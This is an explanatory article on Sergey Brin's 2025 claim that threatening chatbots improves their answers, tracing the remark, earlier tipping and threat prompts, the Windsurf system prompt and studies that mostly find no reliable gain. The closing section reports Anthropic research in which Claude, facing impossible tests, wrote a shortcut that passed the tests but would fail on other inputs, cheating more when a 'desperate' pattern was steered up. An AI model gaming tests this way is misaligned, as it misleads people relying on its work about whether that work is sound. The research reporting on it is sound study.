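# Sergey Brin's 2025 claim that threatening AI models improves their outputs

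## What did Sergey Brin say about threatening AI models?

In May 2025, the podcast All-In released an interview in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that AI models do better if people threaten them, even with physical violence. The remark took less than 30 seconds of a half-hour conversation. The idea was already folklore among people who write prompts for chatbots. Researchers later tested whether threats help, and critics asked whether people should make them. These are separate questions, since a threat could work and still be wrong to make.

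Brin was talking about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. A developer trains such a model on a large amount of text, and the model writes a reply by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The text that a user or developer gives it to answer is called the prompt. Developers usually place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's messages, for instance to answer in French or to keep to questions about a company's products. A threat prompt is an ordinary prompt with an added threat of harm if the model does badly, such as "I will punch you". Because the prediction depends on all of the text supplied, an extra sentence can change the reply even when it has nothing to do with the question, but one has to measure whether the change is an improvement.

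### The exchange in Miami

All-In released the episode, *Sergey Brin, Google Co-Founder* (2025), on 20 May 2025. The Singju Post (2025), which publishes transcripts, gives that as the date of the interview, but the conversation probably took place on 3 May. A schedule that All-In sent its VIP guests lists a live show that day at the Fontainebleau hotel in Miami Beach, and Video Highlight's *Fed Hesitates on Tariffs, The New Mag 7, Death of VC*, a machine-written summary of another All-In episode, lists Brin as a surprise guest at that event.

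Published transcripts of the passage are rough because several people talk at once. The podcast app Metacast's transcript of the opening clips has "if you're certain" instead of "if you threaten them". The Singju Post quotes Brin as saying "We don't circle" where he almost certainly said "circulate". The fullest transcript is from the transcription company Speak, whose page for All-In's *Sergey Brin, Google Co-Founder* also includes timestamps. Together with press reports, the transcripts give a fairly clear picture of what he said.

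The conversation had turned to Deep Research, a Gemini feature that runs many searches on its own and writes up what it finds. Brin said he valued AI most for doing things in a volume he could not manage himself, because reading a thousand search results and following up on each would take him a week. One of the hosts then described his own use of Gemini. Digitpatrox's *Google's Co-Founder Says AI Performs Best When You Threaten It*, a repost of a news article from late May, identifies him as the investor Jason Calacanis. He said he knew nothing about Formula One, so before a driver came on stage he had asked Gemini for the sport's deaths per decade, and then for deaths per mile driven. Gemini first replied that this would be really hard. He gave it permission to take its best shot, and it went ahead. "I get sassy with it," he said, and that "kind of works for me".

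Brin said that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", including other companies' models as well as Google's. He called this "a weird thing" and said people in AI don't "circulate this too much". When a host asked, "If you threaten them?", Brin replied, "Like with physical violence," and added, "people feel weird about that, so we don't really talk about that." Calacanis joked that he had threatened Gemini with not being fabulous and that it had responded to that as well. Brin then said that historically you just say "I'm going to kidnap you if you don't", but the transcripts break up there because another host was trying to ask him something else. By Speak's time stamps, the kidnapping line came 22 seconds after Brin began talking about the subject.

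Calacanis then finished his story. Gemini had suggested counting practice miles too, assumed 100 of them for every mile on the track, and estimated the deaths per mile. He compared the result to an undergraduate's term paper, done in minutes. Brin agreed that it was amazing and said everyone has had the experience of giving AI a task without much hope and then finding that it "actually worked". A host next asked him what AI meant for his children's education, and the conversation did not return to threats.

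The Formula One story only weakly supports what Brin said about it. Calacanis described being cheeky and encouraging, with a joke threat at most, and he did not try the same request politely for comparison. He also changed the task by telling Gemini that a rough estimate would do, which alone could explain why Gemini went from a hesitant reply to a full one.

### What he claimed and what he left out

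Brin described a tendency, so a few failures would not refute his claim, and he said it holds for all models. He also presented it as something that people in the field know but keep quiet about because it makes others uncomfortable. This makes the claim sound like inside knowledge and offers a reason why listeners may not have heard it before.

But he mentioned no experiment, task or model version, and he did not say what "better" means. It could mean more correct answers, longer ones, or fewer refusals. A model might respond to a threat with a longer and more careful-looking answer, for example, while getting the same number of questions right. He also did not say how big the gain was, or whether the threat should go in the user's prompt or the system prompt. Anyone testing the claim has to choose these details, so its defenders can always blame a failed test on the testers' choices.

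The mood was relaxed when Brin made the claim. Laptop Mag's *We don't circulate this much* describes a glass of white wine on the table in front of him, and about fourteen minutes later he observed that nerdy guys sometimes have a little too much wine. The transcripts disagree on whether Brin or a host then admitted to two glasses. The Digitpatrox article says he spoke "jokingly" but credits him with a legitimate point, while Search Engine Journal's *Researchers Test If Sergey Brin's Threat Prompts Improve AI Accuracy* describes him as speaking "seemingly seriously". The kidnapping line sounds like a joke. But Brin also said that rival companies' models behave the same way and explained why the field doesn't talk about it, details that a pure joke wouldn't need, and he took none of it back in the half-hour. He was most likely passing on, in good humour, something he believed to be roughly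 true.

Brin's main sentence is in the present tense, which suggests he thought threats still worked, but he introduced his only worded example with "historically". If he meant that people used to put kidnapping threats in their prompts, the example applies to older models and is little evidence about those on sale in May 2025. He may have meant only that this is the customary threat.

He also did not tell anyone to try threatening AI models. His advice to the audience, near the end of the interview, was to use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

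### How much Brin was in a position to know

People gave the remark weight because it came from Brin. He told the hosts that he had retired about a month before the COVID pandemic, planning to sit in cafés and read physics books, but that this had not lasted. He had already begun going back to the office when a man from OpenAI named Dan asked him at a party what he was doing during the most transformative moment in the history of computer science. By his own account, he returned without "any real executive responsibilities" and was free to look into every part of the work. He still had influence at Google. When he found an internal page listing Gemini among the tools Google's staff were not to use for coding, he raised it with the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the rule was dropped.

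A year or two before the interview, Brin had been "really very close" with pre-training, the stage in which developers use enormous computing power to teach a model to predict text. More recently he had moved to post-training, which shapes how the model responds to people. He connected the move with the arrival of "thinking" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Developers doing post-training look closely at how replies vary with the wording of a prompt, so Brin's background put him in a good position to notice an effect of threats or to hear colleagues talk about one. But his own experiments during his time with pre-training were "little baby experiments", run mostly for fun and so that he could say he had done it, and he did not link the claim about threats to any of them. Work on Gemini also provides no direct evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's models,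 which "all models" includes. His statement is informed hearsay, which is a decent reason to run a test, but test results should override it.

He has stayed close to Gemini since. STVP's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a talk recorded at Stanford's engineering school, introduced him that December as an active co-founder and board member of Alphabet, Google's parent company, who was involved in the Gemini effort. *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes him as saying that staying retired "would've been a big mistake". *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, August 2026) cited two people familiar with his remarks who said he had been urging key AI staff to commit fully to the model. Neither Brin nor Google appears to have publicly clarified the Miami remark or produced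 evidence for it.

### How the remark spread, and what happened to the wording

All-In first promoted the remark by including it in the short clips that open the episode. Brin's comment on threats and physical violence comes seventeen seconds in, without the Formula One story that led up to it or the word "historically". A post on the Reddit forum r/singularity then condensed the passage to a few lines, and Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you* embedded that post. Other technology and marketing sites followed in the last third of May. Some treated the remark as a usable tip. Windows Report's *Google Co-founder Says AI Responds Better When You Threaten It* suggested that readers with a disappointing assistant might threaten it, and added "I'm not even joking here". Laptop Mag immediately raised the worry that people who bully a chatbot will end up bullying each other.

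News outlets quoted Brin differently. Windows Central stays close to the transcripts, except that its kidnapping line ends in "blah blah blah blah". Laptop Mag and MediaPost's *Google's Brin Claims AI Works Better When Threatened* also print some version of this, so he very probably said it and the transcription software dropped it. The difference doesn't affect his meaning. MediaPost's other change matters more. It quotes Brin as saying that models do better "when you threaten them with physical violence", which makes violence a condition for the effect, whereas on stage he gave violence as an example after a host questioned the word "threaten".

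dev.ua's *Google co-founder claims AI works better when threatened*, a Ukrainian report, lost the hedge on the way through translation. "Tend to do better" became "perform better", which turns a tendency into a rule. (Its English text also contains the sentence "He says the threat of AI makes him work better", a different theory altogether.)

Search Engine Journal's version is the most misleading because it runs the kidnapping line straight into Brin's later comment about trying something on an AI and finding that it "actually worked". This makes him seem surprised that a threat had worked. In the transcripts, Calacanis's account of the practice miles comes between the two remarks, and Brin is marvelling at how well Gemini handled a hard research question.

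The same article quotes the researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who later tested the claim as writing that threats "have been endorsed by" Brin. That wording is stronger than his remarks on stage, where he described the trick and explained why people in his field avoid mentioning it, but did not recommend it.

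## Where did the idea of threatening or tipping a chatbot come from?

People had been putting threats and bribes into prompts for at least two years before Brin's remark, often as a joke. A few then tested whether it helped. Most of those tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2, which their developers replaced long ago, so the results may not hold for current models.

### A death threat and a $200 tip

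An early example comes from Max Woolf, a machine learning engineer. In March 2023 OpenAI began letting outside developers build on ChatGPT's model and write their own system prompts. Woolf used one to make the model imitate GLaDOS, the evil computer in the Portal video games. He told it to speak in a flat, terse tone, never admit to being a language model and never refuse a question, and to obey these rules in every response "or you will DIE". Woolf later said he found the trick by accident and that the bot behaved flawlessly once he added the threat.

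He had also revised the prompt several times, put the rules in capitals and repeated some of them, so the threat may not have made the difference. And he wanted the model to follow rules about style, which is different from answering more questions correctly.

The idea of tipping a chatbot spread through a post on X by the programmer Theia Vogel on 1 December 2023. Vogel had joked about ChatGPT wanting a tip for checking code, and another user wondered whether a tip would improve its work. Vogel then asked it for a piece of code, five times with each of three added sentences, which refused a tip, promised $20 or promised $200 for "a perfect solution". Mauran reported in *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'* that the answers were 11% longer than average with the $200 promise, 6% longer with the $20 promise and 2% shorter with the refusal. Vogel guessed that the model had learned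 from internet text in which offers of money go with longer answers.

Five answers per version is very few, since a model's replies to the same request vary in length. Length is also a poor measure of quality, because a model can write more by repeating itself or explaining things the user already knows, and the length of code doesn't show whether it runs. Vogel's figures covered only length, but Windows Central called the comparison "a new study" and added accuracy in the headline *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*.

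Later that month the trick appeared in an academic paper, *Principled Instructions Are All You Need* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, 2023), which listed 26 principles for writing prompts. One was to promise a tip, and another was to include the phrase "You will be penalized". The researchers reported that their principles improved the quality of GPT-4's answers by 57.7% on average and their accuracy by 36.4%. But those averages cover the whole list, which also includes ordinary good advice such as naming the intended audience and giving examples.

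### Tips and right answers

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, took the idea from Vogel's post and tested it on 11,000 questions with known answers. The questions came from 11 tasks, such as spotting sarcasm in tweets, judging whether a film review was positive and solving school maths problems. The researchers added a sentence about tipping to each prompt and tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2. The table gives the share of correct answers. The numbers after "Llama 2" are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

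| Added sentence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| No tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 tip | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 tip | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 tip | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

ChatGPT's scores hardly changed, and every sentence about tipping left them slightly below the baseline. The smallest Llama improved by almost 11 points with a $10 tip, but the biggest got worse as the promised sum rose, and lost eight points at $1,000. If the models were working harder for money, larger tips should have helped more. Salinas and Morstatter suggest instead that larger models are less easily swayed by irrelevant words. They also point out that Bsharat and colleagues had human judges rate the answers, and that the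 benefit of tipping mostly shrank when they scored answers against a key themselves.

### Woolf's stories and articles

Woolf was also sceptical of length. In February 2024 he published a test in which there was a correct length. He asked GPT-3.5 for stories about AI, Taylor Swift, McDonald's and beach volleyball, which averaged 1,834 characters. He then told it to write exactly 200 characters, which is hard for a language model because it handles text in chunks of varying length and can't easily count characters.

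He scored each story by its squared error, which is the difference between its length and 200 characters, multiplied by itself. A story of 250 characters scores 50 × 50 = 2,500, and one of 300 scores 10,000, so doubling the difference quadruples the score. He averaged the scores over 100 stories for each prompt, and a lower average was better.

Woolf tried nine rewards, including a $500 tip, world peace, entry into Heaven and making the model's mother proud. He also tried nine threats, including fines, dismissal, a bad case of COVID-19 and death. World peace was the most effective reward. Among the threats, a $1,000 fine worked well, and the death threat worked much better in capitals. Larger sums of money did not consistently work better. A $500 tip and a $100,000 bonus both reduced the error, but a $1,000 tip produced too many overlong stories.

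He then paired each reward, or none, with each threat, or none, and generated 30 stories for each of the 100 combinations. He reran the best six with 200 stories each. The winning prompt combined a promise that the model would meet its true love if it followed the rules with a warning that all its friends would abandon it if it didn't.

For most of the prompts, however, the story lengths did not differ significantly from those of stories written without any incentive. A few did pass the usual threshold, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. Woolf did not rely on these results, because anyone who tries dozens of prompts should expect a few to pass by luck.

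To test quality, he had GPT-4 write a short news article about kittens playing beach volleyball with Taylor Swift under each of the 100 combinations. He then asked GPT-4, acting as a newspaper editor, whether each article was good enough to print without changes, and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. He found no pattern. The top article, with a score of 95, came from a prompt that promised to make the model's mother proud and threatened it with losing its job, both of which had done badly in the first test. Another high-scoring article came from a prompt with no incentive. With only one article per combination and a model as the judge, the test could have missed a modest effect.

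Woolf called the overall result inconclusive and said he would need new experiments with larger samples.

### Emotional appeals and insults

Other researchers had started with encouragement. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote 11 sentences to add to prompts, based on psychological theories of motivation, and called the method EmotionPrompt. One sentence was "This is very important to my career", and the closest to a threat was "You'd better be sure". They tested the method on 45 tasks with six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported relative improvements of 8% on a set of simpler tasks and 115% on a harder set.

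The second figure is a percentage gain on low scores. On the harder tasks, a score of 0 means random guessing and 100 means the level of human experts. Across all six models and all 11 sentences, the average score rose from 10.16 to 10.61. Choosing the best sentence after seeing the results raises it to 11.92, a gain of 17%. On a second set of prompts, written by a program, the same choice raises the score from 2.39 to 7.47, a gain of 213%. The average of those two gains is 115%. Picking the best of 11 sentences afterwards will usually show an improvement even if the sentences only change the scores at random.

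On the simpler tasks, when the prompt contained no worked examples, the average rose by a third of a point. GPT-4's score fell from 80.75 to 78.96.

Li and colleagues also asked 106 people to rate GPT-4's answers to 30 questions, with and without an emotional sentence added to the prompt. Ratings for performance, truthfulness and responsibility were 10.9% higher on average when the sentence was included. This is better evidence that the sentences affected the answers, though the ratings measure what readers liked and varied widely from person to person.

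*NegativePrompt* (2024) repeated the experiment with ten negative emotional sentences on five models and reported that these also helped. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that adding a fixed emotional opening to prompts usually changes average accuracy only slightly, and that the effect varies with the task, the model and the emotion.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closer to Brin's claim in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, a study of politeness whose rudest prompt contained a threat. They wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them. The most polite English prompt began "Could you please". The rudest included the insult "scum bag" and the threat "you know what will happen" if the model gave reasons for its answer. In the rudest Chinese prompt, the threat was, in effect, that the model would be dead if it gave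 reasons.

On a broad multiple-choice exam in English, GPT-3.5 scored 60.02 with the most polite prompt and 51.93 with the rudest. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 55.11 to 28.44. GPT-4 stayed fairly steady, scoring 75.82 with the most polite prompt and 76.47 with the rudest. Its best score, 79.09, came with a plain instruction. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 did best with a curt command and worst with the abusive prompt.

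The insult and the threat appeared in the same prompt, so nobody can tell from these scores which one lowered performance. Refusals probably account for much of Llama's large drop. In a separate test of bias, Llama often declined to answer the rudest prompts. The base version of Llama, which had not yet been trained to be a chatbot, still scored 51.19 on the exam under an equivalent insult.

The same researchers also asked for summaries of two or three sentences, and the rudest prompt threatened the model if it wrote more. GPT-3.5's Japanese summaries grew from about 138 characters with the curt command to 188 with the threat.

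*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026) has since compared 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses and again found that the effect of politeness depends on the language and the model.

### The Windsurf prompt

In February 2025 a far more elaborate threat turned up in a commercial product. The programmer Simon Willison had heard that Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, had an odd system prompt. He installed the app, searched its files for the word "cancer" and published what he found in *Leaked Windsurf prompt*.

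The prompt cast the model as an expert coder who "desperately needs money" for their mother's cancer treatment. In this scenario, Codeium, the company that made Windsurf, had graciously allowed the coder to pretend to be an AI, and the coder's predecessor "was killed for not validating their work themselves". Codeium would pay the model $1 billion if it completed the task without making unnecessary changes.

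Willison was surprised, because he thought this style of prompting had gone out of fashion and newer models didn't need it. He wondered whether Codeium had test results showing otherwise. Andy Zhang, a Windsurf engineer, replied that the prompt was "purely for r&d" and that the company did not use it for Cascade (the editor's assistant) or "anything production". Customers had the text on their computers, but by Zhang's account it did not affect the answers they got. He did not say whether it had helped in the company's experiments. Researchers later tested a version of the prompt.

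### Why the belief survives

A user who gets a poor answer, adds a threat or a tip, and then gets a better answer may credit the threat or tip even if it made no difference. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both good and weak answers. People also tend to change a prompt after an unusually bad answer, when the next attempt would probably be better whatever they typed. To find out whether the change helped, they would have to run both versions many times, which few people do for an everyday question.

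For her article on Vogel's post, Mauran asked ChatGPT about the former congressman George Santos with and without offering a $200 tip, and the answer with the tip was longer and more thorough. When she asked about the best films of 2023, the version with the tip produced two top-ten lists instead of one. She wrote that Vogel "might be on to something", but that it was hard to prove.

Even a meaningless change to a prompt can appear to fix a mistake. When Salinas and Morstatter added a single space at the start or end of a prompt, ChatGPT changed more than 500 of its 11,000 answers, but its overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.2 points. Depending on the question, a user could have seen the space turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one.

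Asking the same question many times removes some of this luck, but a result for one question may not carry over to others. In March 2025, the Wharton group that would later test threats compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" in *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025). They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each one 100 times with each wording. On one question GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and on another it was right 63 points more often with the other. These differences largely cancelled out over the whole set. The only significant difference was in GPT-4o mini, which got slightly more questions right in most of its 100 attempts when the prompt said "Please".

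Social media probably strengthens the belief, since a threat that seems to work makes a better post than one that does nothing. Woolf warned about this kind of confirmation bias before he ran his tests, yet an inconclusive result still left him convinced that there was a pattern.

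## Do threats improve a model's answers?

Threats do not reliably improve a model's answers. Most researchers who have tested them since Brin's remark found that the share of correct answers stayed about the same or fell. Some models did better with a particular threat, but the gains were usually small, and other models did not improve with the same wording.

### The Wharton test

In August 2025, the Wharton group that had earlier compared "please" with "I order you" tested Brin's claim directly. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. The first was GPQA Diamond, the 198 science questions from the earlier test, on which people with a PhD in the subject score about 65%. The second was 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%.

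The researchers tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini) and two Google models (Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They asked each model every question 25 times as a baseline and 25 times with each of eight added texts, for a total of about 335,000 answers.

Four of the added texts were threats. "If you get this wrong, I will punch you!" is the closest to what Brin described. Another threatened to report the model to HR, and another to kick a puppy. The fourth was a mock email from "Dan" to "Ethan" (two of the researchers' first names) saying the model would have to be shut down and replaced unless it got the question right in all 100 trials.

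In two of the other four prompts, the researchers promised the model a tip of either a thousand dollars or a trillion dollars. In the third, they told it that the answer was very important to the user's career. The fourth, which they called "Mom Cancer", was the Windsurf prompt about the sick mother and the killed predecessor, with Wharton in place of Codeium.

Testing eight texts on five models gave 40 comparisons with the baseline on each benchmark. Five were statistically significant on GPQA Diamond, all with the Gemini models. Ten were significant on MMLU-Pro, nine with the Gemini models and one with o4-mini. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 40 at the usual threshold, so some of the texts probably had an effect. But some effects raised scores and others lowered them, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed no significant differences.

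Most of the differences were also small. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score differed from its baseline by four percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, when the prompt included the sentence about the user's career. A test this precise would probably detect a five-point gain from threats, but a one-point gain could fail to show up.

Two prompts had larger effects, both on MMLU-Pro. The email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores because they tended to respond to it instead of answering the question. "Mom Cancer" raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by almost ten points, the study's best result for any prompt resembling a threat. But the prompt also cast the model as an expert, offered it a fortune and told it to complete the task fully, so the score doesn't show whether mentioning the dead predecessor helped. Meincke and colleagues treat the gain as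 a quirk of one model and advise people to write simple, clear instructions instead.

The study is good evidence against a large, general benefit from threats, but Brin spoke of "all models" and the researchers tested only five. None came from Anthropic or Meta, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced all five. The researchers did not try a kidnapping threat, and they used only multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the open-ended research request that prompted Brin's remark.

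### Large swings on single questions

The added texts seemed to matter much more on individual questions, where some scores rose by as much as 36 points and others fell by as much as 35. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which text would help on which question, so a user would not know which threat to choose.

Some of these swings are also likely to be luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and a threat makes no difference. Its score over 25 attempts will typically be off by

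√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

The score with the threat varies by the same amount, so the typical error in the difference between the two is

√(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

A 36-point gain means nine more correct answers out of 25, which in this example would happen by luck about once in 130 comparisons. If all 198 GPQA questions were like this, adding a sentence that had no effect would still produce such a gain on one or two of them for each model. Real questions vary less than this on average, because a model gets many of them right or wrong nearly every time. But the researchers made thousands of these comparisons, so the largest swing would look impressive even if none of the added sentences had any effect.

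Some of the effects on single questions are probably real. The differences of more than 60 points in the group's March test came from 100 attempts per wording, so the typical error is about seven points. A 36-point difference over 25 attempts is much weaker evidence that a threat had an effect.

### A paper that reported huge gains

*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, July 2025) seems to be the paper most favourable to Brin's claim. It draws on 3,390 responses from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini on ten kinds of task, including policy analysis, medical ethics, translation and programming, and reports "performance enhancements" of up to 1,336%.

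An ordinary reader would not recognize most of its threats as threats. One prompt says that the decision has serious consequences, another that senior leadership requires the analysis, and a third that the deadline is urgent. A fourth warns that people will be harmed if the analysis is inadequate, and the fifth tells the model it is a senior expert whose professional reputation depends on the work. None threatens to hurt the model or shut it down.

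The scoring is a bigger problem, because none of the 11 measures Samancioglu used covers accuracy. They include length, number of sentences, formal wording and similarity to reference texts on the subject. The 1,336% figure is an increase in formal language when Claude was told to analyse policy as a senior expert, and one would expect that instruction to make a model write more formally.

A programming example shows how poorly these scores measure quality. When asked for a Python function to sort a list of whole numbers, the model wrote two lines that call Python's built-in sorting command, which is all the job needs. The "threat" prompt asked for code for important systems "where failure could have serious consequences", and the model wrote 1,247 characters, with input checks, error messages and a loop to confirm that the sorting had worked. The paper counts the 1,302% increase in length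 as an improvement. Some programmers would welcome the extra checks, but that prompt had asked for a different product. The longer version also has a mistake. Its documentation says it returns an empty list if something goes wrong, but the code stops with an error.

The paper suggests that telling a model the stakes are high makes its answers longer and more formal, but it doesn't show whether those answers are more often correct, so it doesn't contradict the Wharton results.

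### Insults are a different test

Unlike an insult, a threat includes a bad consequence for a wrong answer, but press coverage and social media often treat rudeness and threats as the same technique.

The best-known result on rudeness comes from *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), a Pennsylvania State University study that tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions written by ChatGPT, each in five tones. A very polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" None of the prompts contained a threat. Over ten runs, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 80.8% with the very polite prompts, 82.2% with no added text and 84.8% with the very rude ones.

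A difference of four percentage points on a 50-question test is two questions. The differences were statistically significant, but the significance tests compared repeated runs of the same 50 questions. They show that the gap was consistent on those questions, but give little evidence about whether it would appear on a different set.

The four-point gap between very rude and very polite prompts shrank to 0.4 points when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the same 50 questions on GPT-4o in February 2026. Their follow-up, which has the same main title as the first paper, *Mind Your Tone*, reports 82.6% for the very rude prompts and 82.2% for the very polite ones. The plain questions now came last, at 80.4%.

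In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of polite and insulting wording on 1,446 questions from six subjects, using GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Tone made a significant difference only for GPT and Llama in some humanities subjects, where rudeness lowered scores. The effects mostly disappeared when the researchers pooled results across subjects.

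### Death threats on newer models

The 2026 follow-up also included real threats. Dobariya and Kumar took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and put them to four models in seven tones. The threatening prompts included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you" and a warning that the model would face its death.

Two months later, the same pair published a second test on the same questions, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026). They told the models to show their reasoning step by step and kept all the added texts to about 20 words. The new threat was that the model's "environment will be wiped and permanently terminated" if it chose the wrong option. The table gives the share of correct answers in both tests, averaged over ten runs.

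| Model | May 2026, neutral | May 2026, threat | July 2026, neutral | July 2026, threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 88.2% | 87.0% |

In May, threats lowered the scores of three models, and GPT-5 nano lost 11 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained a small but statistically significant 1.3 points, and it scored higher with threats than with any of the other six tones. Someone who saw only that model's results might have concluded that Brin was right.

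In July, each model's score changed by less than two points, and three of the four moved in the opposite direction from before. Gemini 2.5 Flash now did worse with a threat, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano did slightly better. If a model responded consistently to threats, changing the wording and instructions should not have reversed the effect.

The May threats also contained abuse, such as "You are the worst of all scumbags", which may have caused some of the drop in scores. Insults without a threat lowered GPT-5 nano's score by about four points in that test, compared with 11 for the threatening prompts. The July threat left out the abuse but told the model to "answer this instantly", so it doesn't test the effect of a threat alone either.

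The request to reason step by step probably improved the answers far more than any change of tone. With neutral prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 17 points higher in July than in May. The researchers also changed some other settings, but having a model write out its reasoning is a well-established way to improve its answers, and users can ask for it.

The July test also gives a reason to distrust long answers. With the threat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 18% more than with the neutral prompt and Flash Lite wrote 31% more, but both got slightly fewer questions right. A user comparing two replies by eye could easily have preferred the one written under threat because it was longer.

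### Code and other tasks

Multiple-choice tests would miss a benefit that appears only in longer work. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested models on coding instead. They wrote a standard prompt for each of eight ways people try to influence colleagues, such as flattery, rational argument and offers of exchange. They then collected about 180,000 pieces of code from five open-weight models, which anyone can download. The tasks were a mix of programming puzzles and real bugs in existing software.

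The tactic closest to a threat was "pressure", which in the workplace research covers demands and threats. The pressure prompts stressed urgency and were associated with code that was less secure and less often correct. Deaconu and colleagues point out that pressure also tends to backfire on people, and an analysis of 49 samples of workers found that it reliably made their work worse.

The most encouraging result for threats comes from a model that is tiny by the standards of commercial chatbots. In *Under Pressure* (2026), Qwen 3.5 0.8B attempted four tasks five times under each of eight emotional framings. It passed every test in 9 of 20 runs with a threat and in 1 of 20 with a calm prompt. The gap is large, but with only four tasks, success on one or two of them could account for most of it. A prompt about winning approval worked as well as the threat, so the prompt did not need to be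 violent to get this result.

Threatening another small model, Mistral 7B, with a financial loss did not improve its performance. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the threat raised the model's rating of its own motivation from 81 to 89 and made its answers about 4% longer, but its performance score went from 5.11 to 5.06, a difference well within chance. Promises of money were no more dependable in *Artificial Effort* (2026). A model that did better on one task when offered money often did worse on another, with no visible pattern.

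### How a threat could work without fear

The word "punch" in a prompt can change a model's answer even if the model feels no fear. Deaconu and colleagues attribute the effect of pressure to the model's training text, where the phrasing of a request is correlated with the kind of reply that follows. For example, commands may tend to come before short, direct replies, and formal requests before longer, better-organised ones. A threat changes which of these patterns the prompt resembles.

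A threat could help if it makes the prompt look like one where mistakes have serious consequences, since careful checking may follow such prompts more often. A user could get the same effect by saying that accuracy matters and asking the model to check its work. A threat could hurt if it gives the model something else to write about, as the shutdown email did with Gemini.

Hostile prompts also tend to contain instructions. The rude prompt in the July 2026 test included instructions not to waste the user's time or "give any extra text". Kumar and Dobariya looked at 25 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got wrong with this prompt and right with the neutral one. In about 20 of them, the model picked a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. In one, a physics problem about launching something from a moving truck, the model given the rude prompt applied the standard formula for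 a launch from the ground and dismissed the truck's speed as irrelevant. With the neutral prompt, it wrote more than 20 times as much, worked out the effect of the truck's motion and checked all four options. The demand for brevity explains this failure at least as well as the rudeness does.

Safety training may also get in the way. Dobariya and Kumar suggested that GPT-5 nano did so badly in May because it treated hostile prompts as attempts to break its rules and focused on guarding against them. They called this explanation speculative, and it fits poorly with their next test, in which the model did slightly better when threatened with termination.

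### Desperation and cheating

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, have looked for something closer to an emotional mechanism. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They found a pattern for each emotion by averaging the activity for that emotion and subtracting the average across all of them. The pattern for "desperate", for instance, makes the model more likely to produce words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt".

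The researchers could then artificially strengthen a pattern while the model worked, which they call steering. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes programming tasks that the model could not complete without cheating. In one, Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After several failures, it wrote a shortcut based on a mathematical property that all the test lists shared. The shortcut passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failure and faded once the tests passed. Across a set of similar tasks, strengthening "desperate" made Claude cheat more often, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less.

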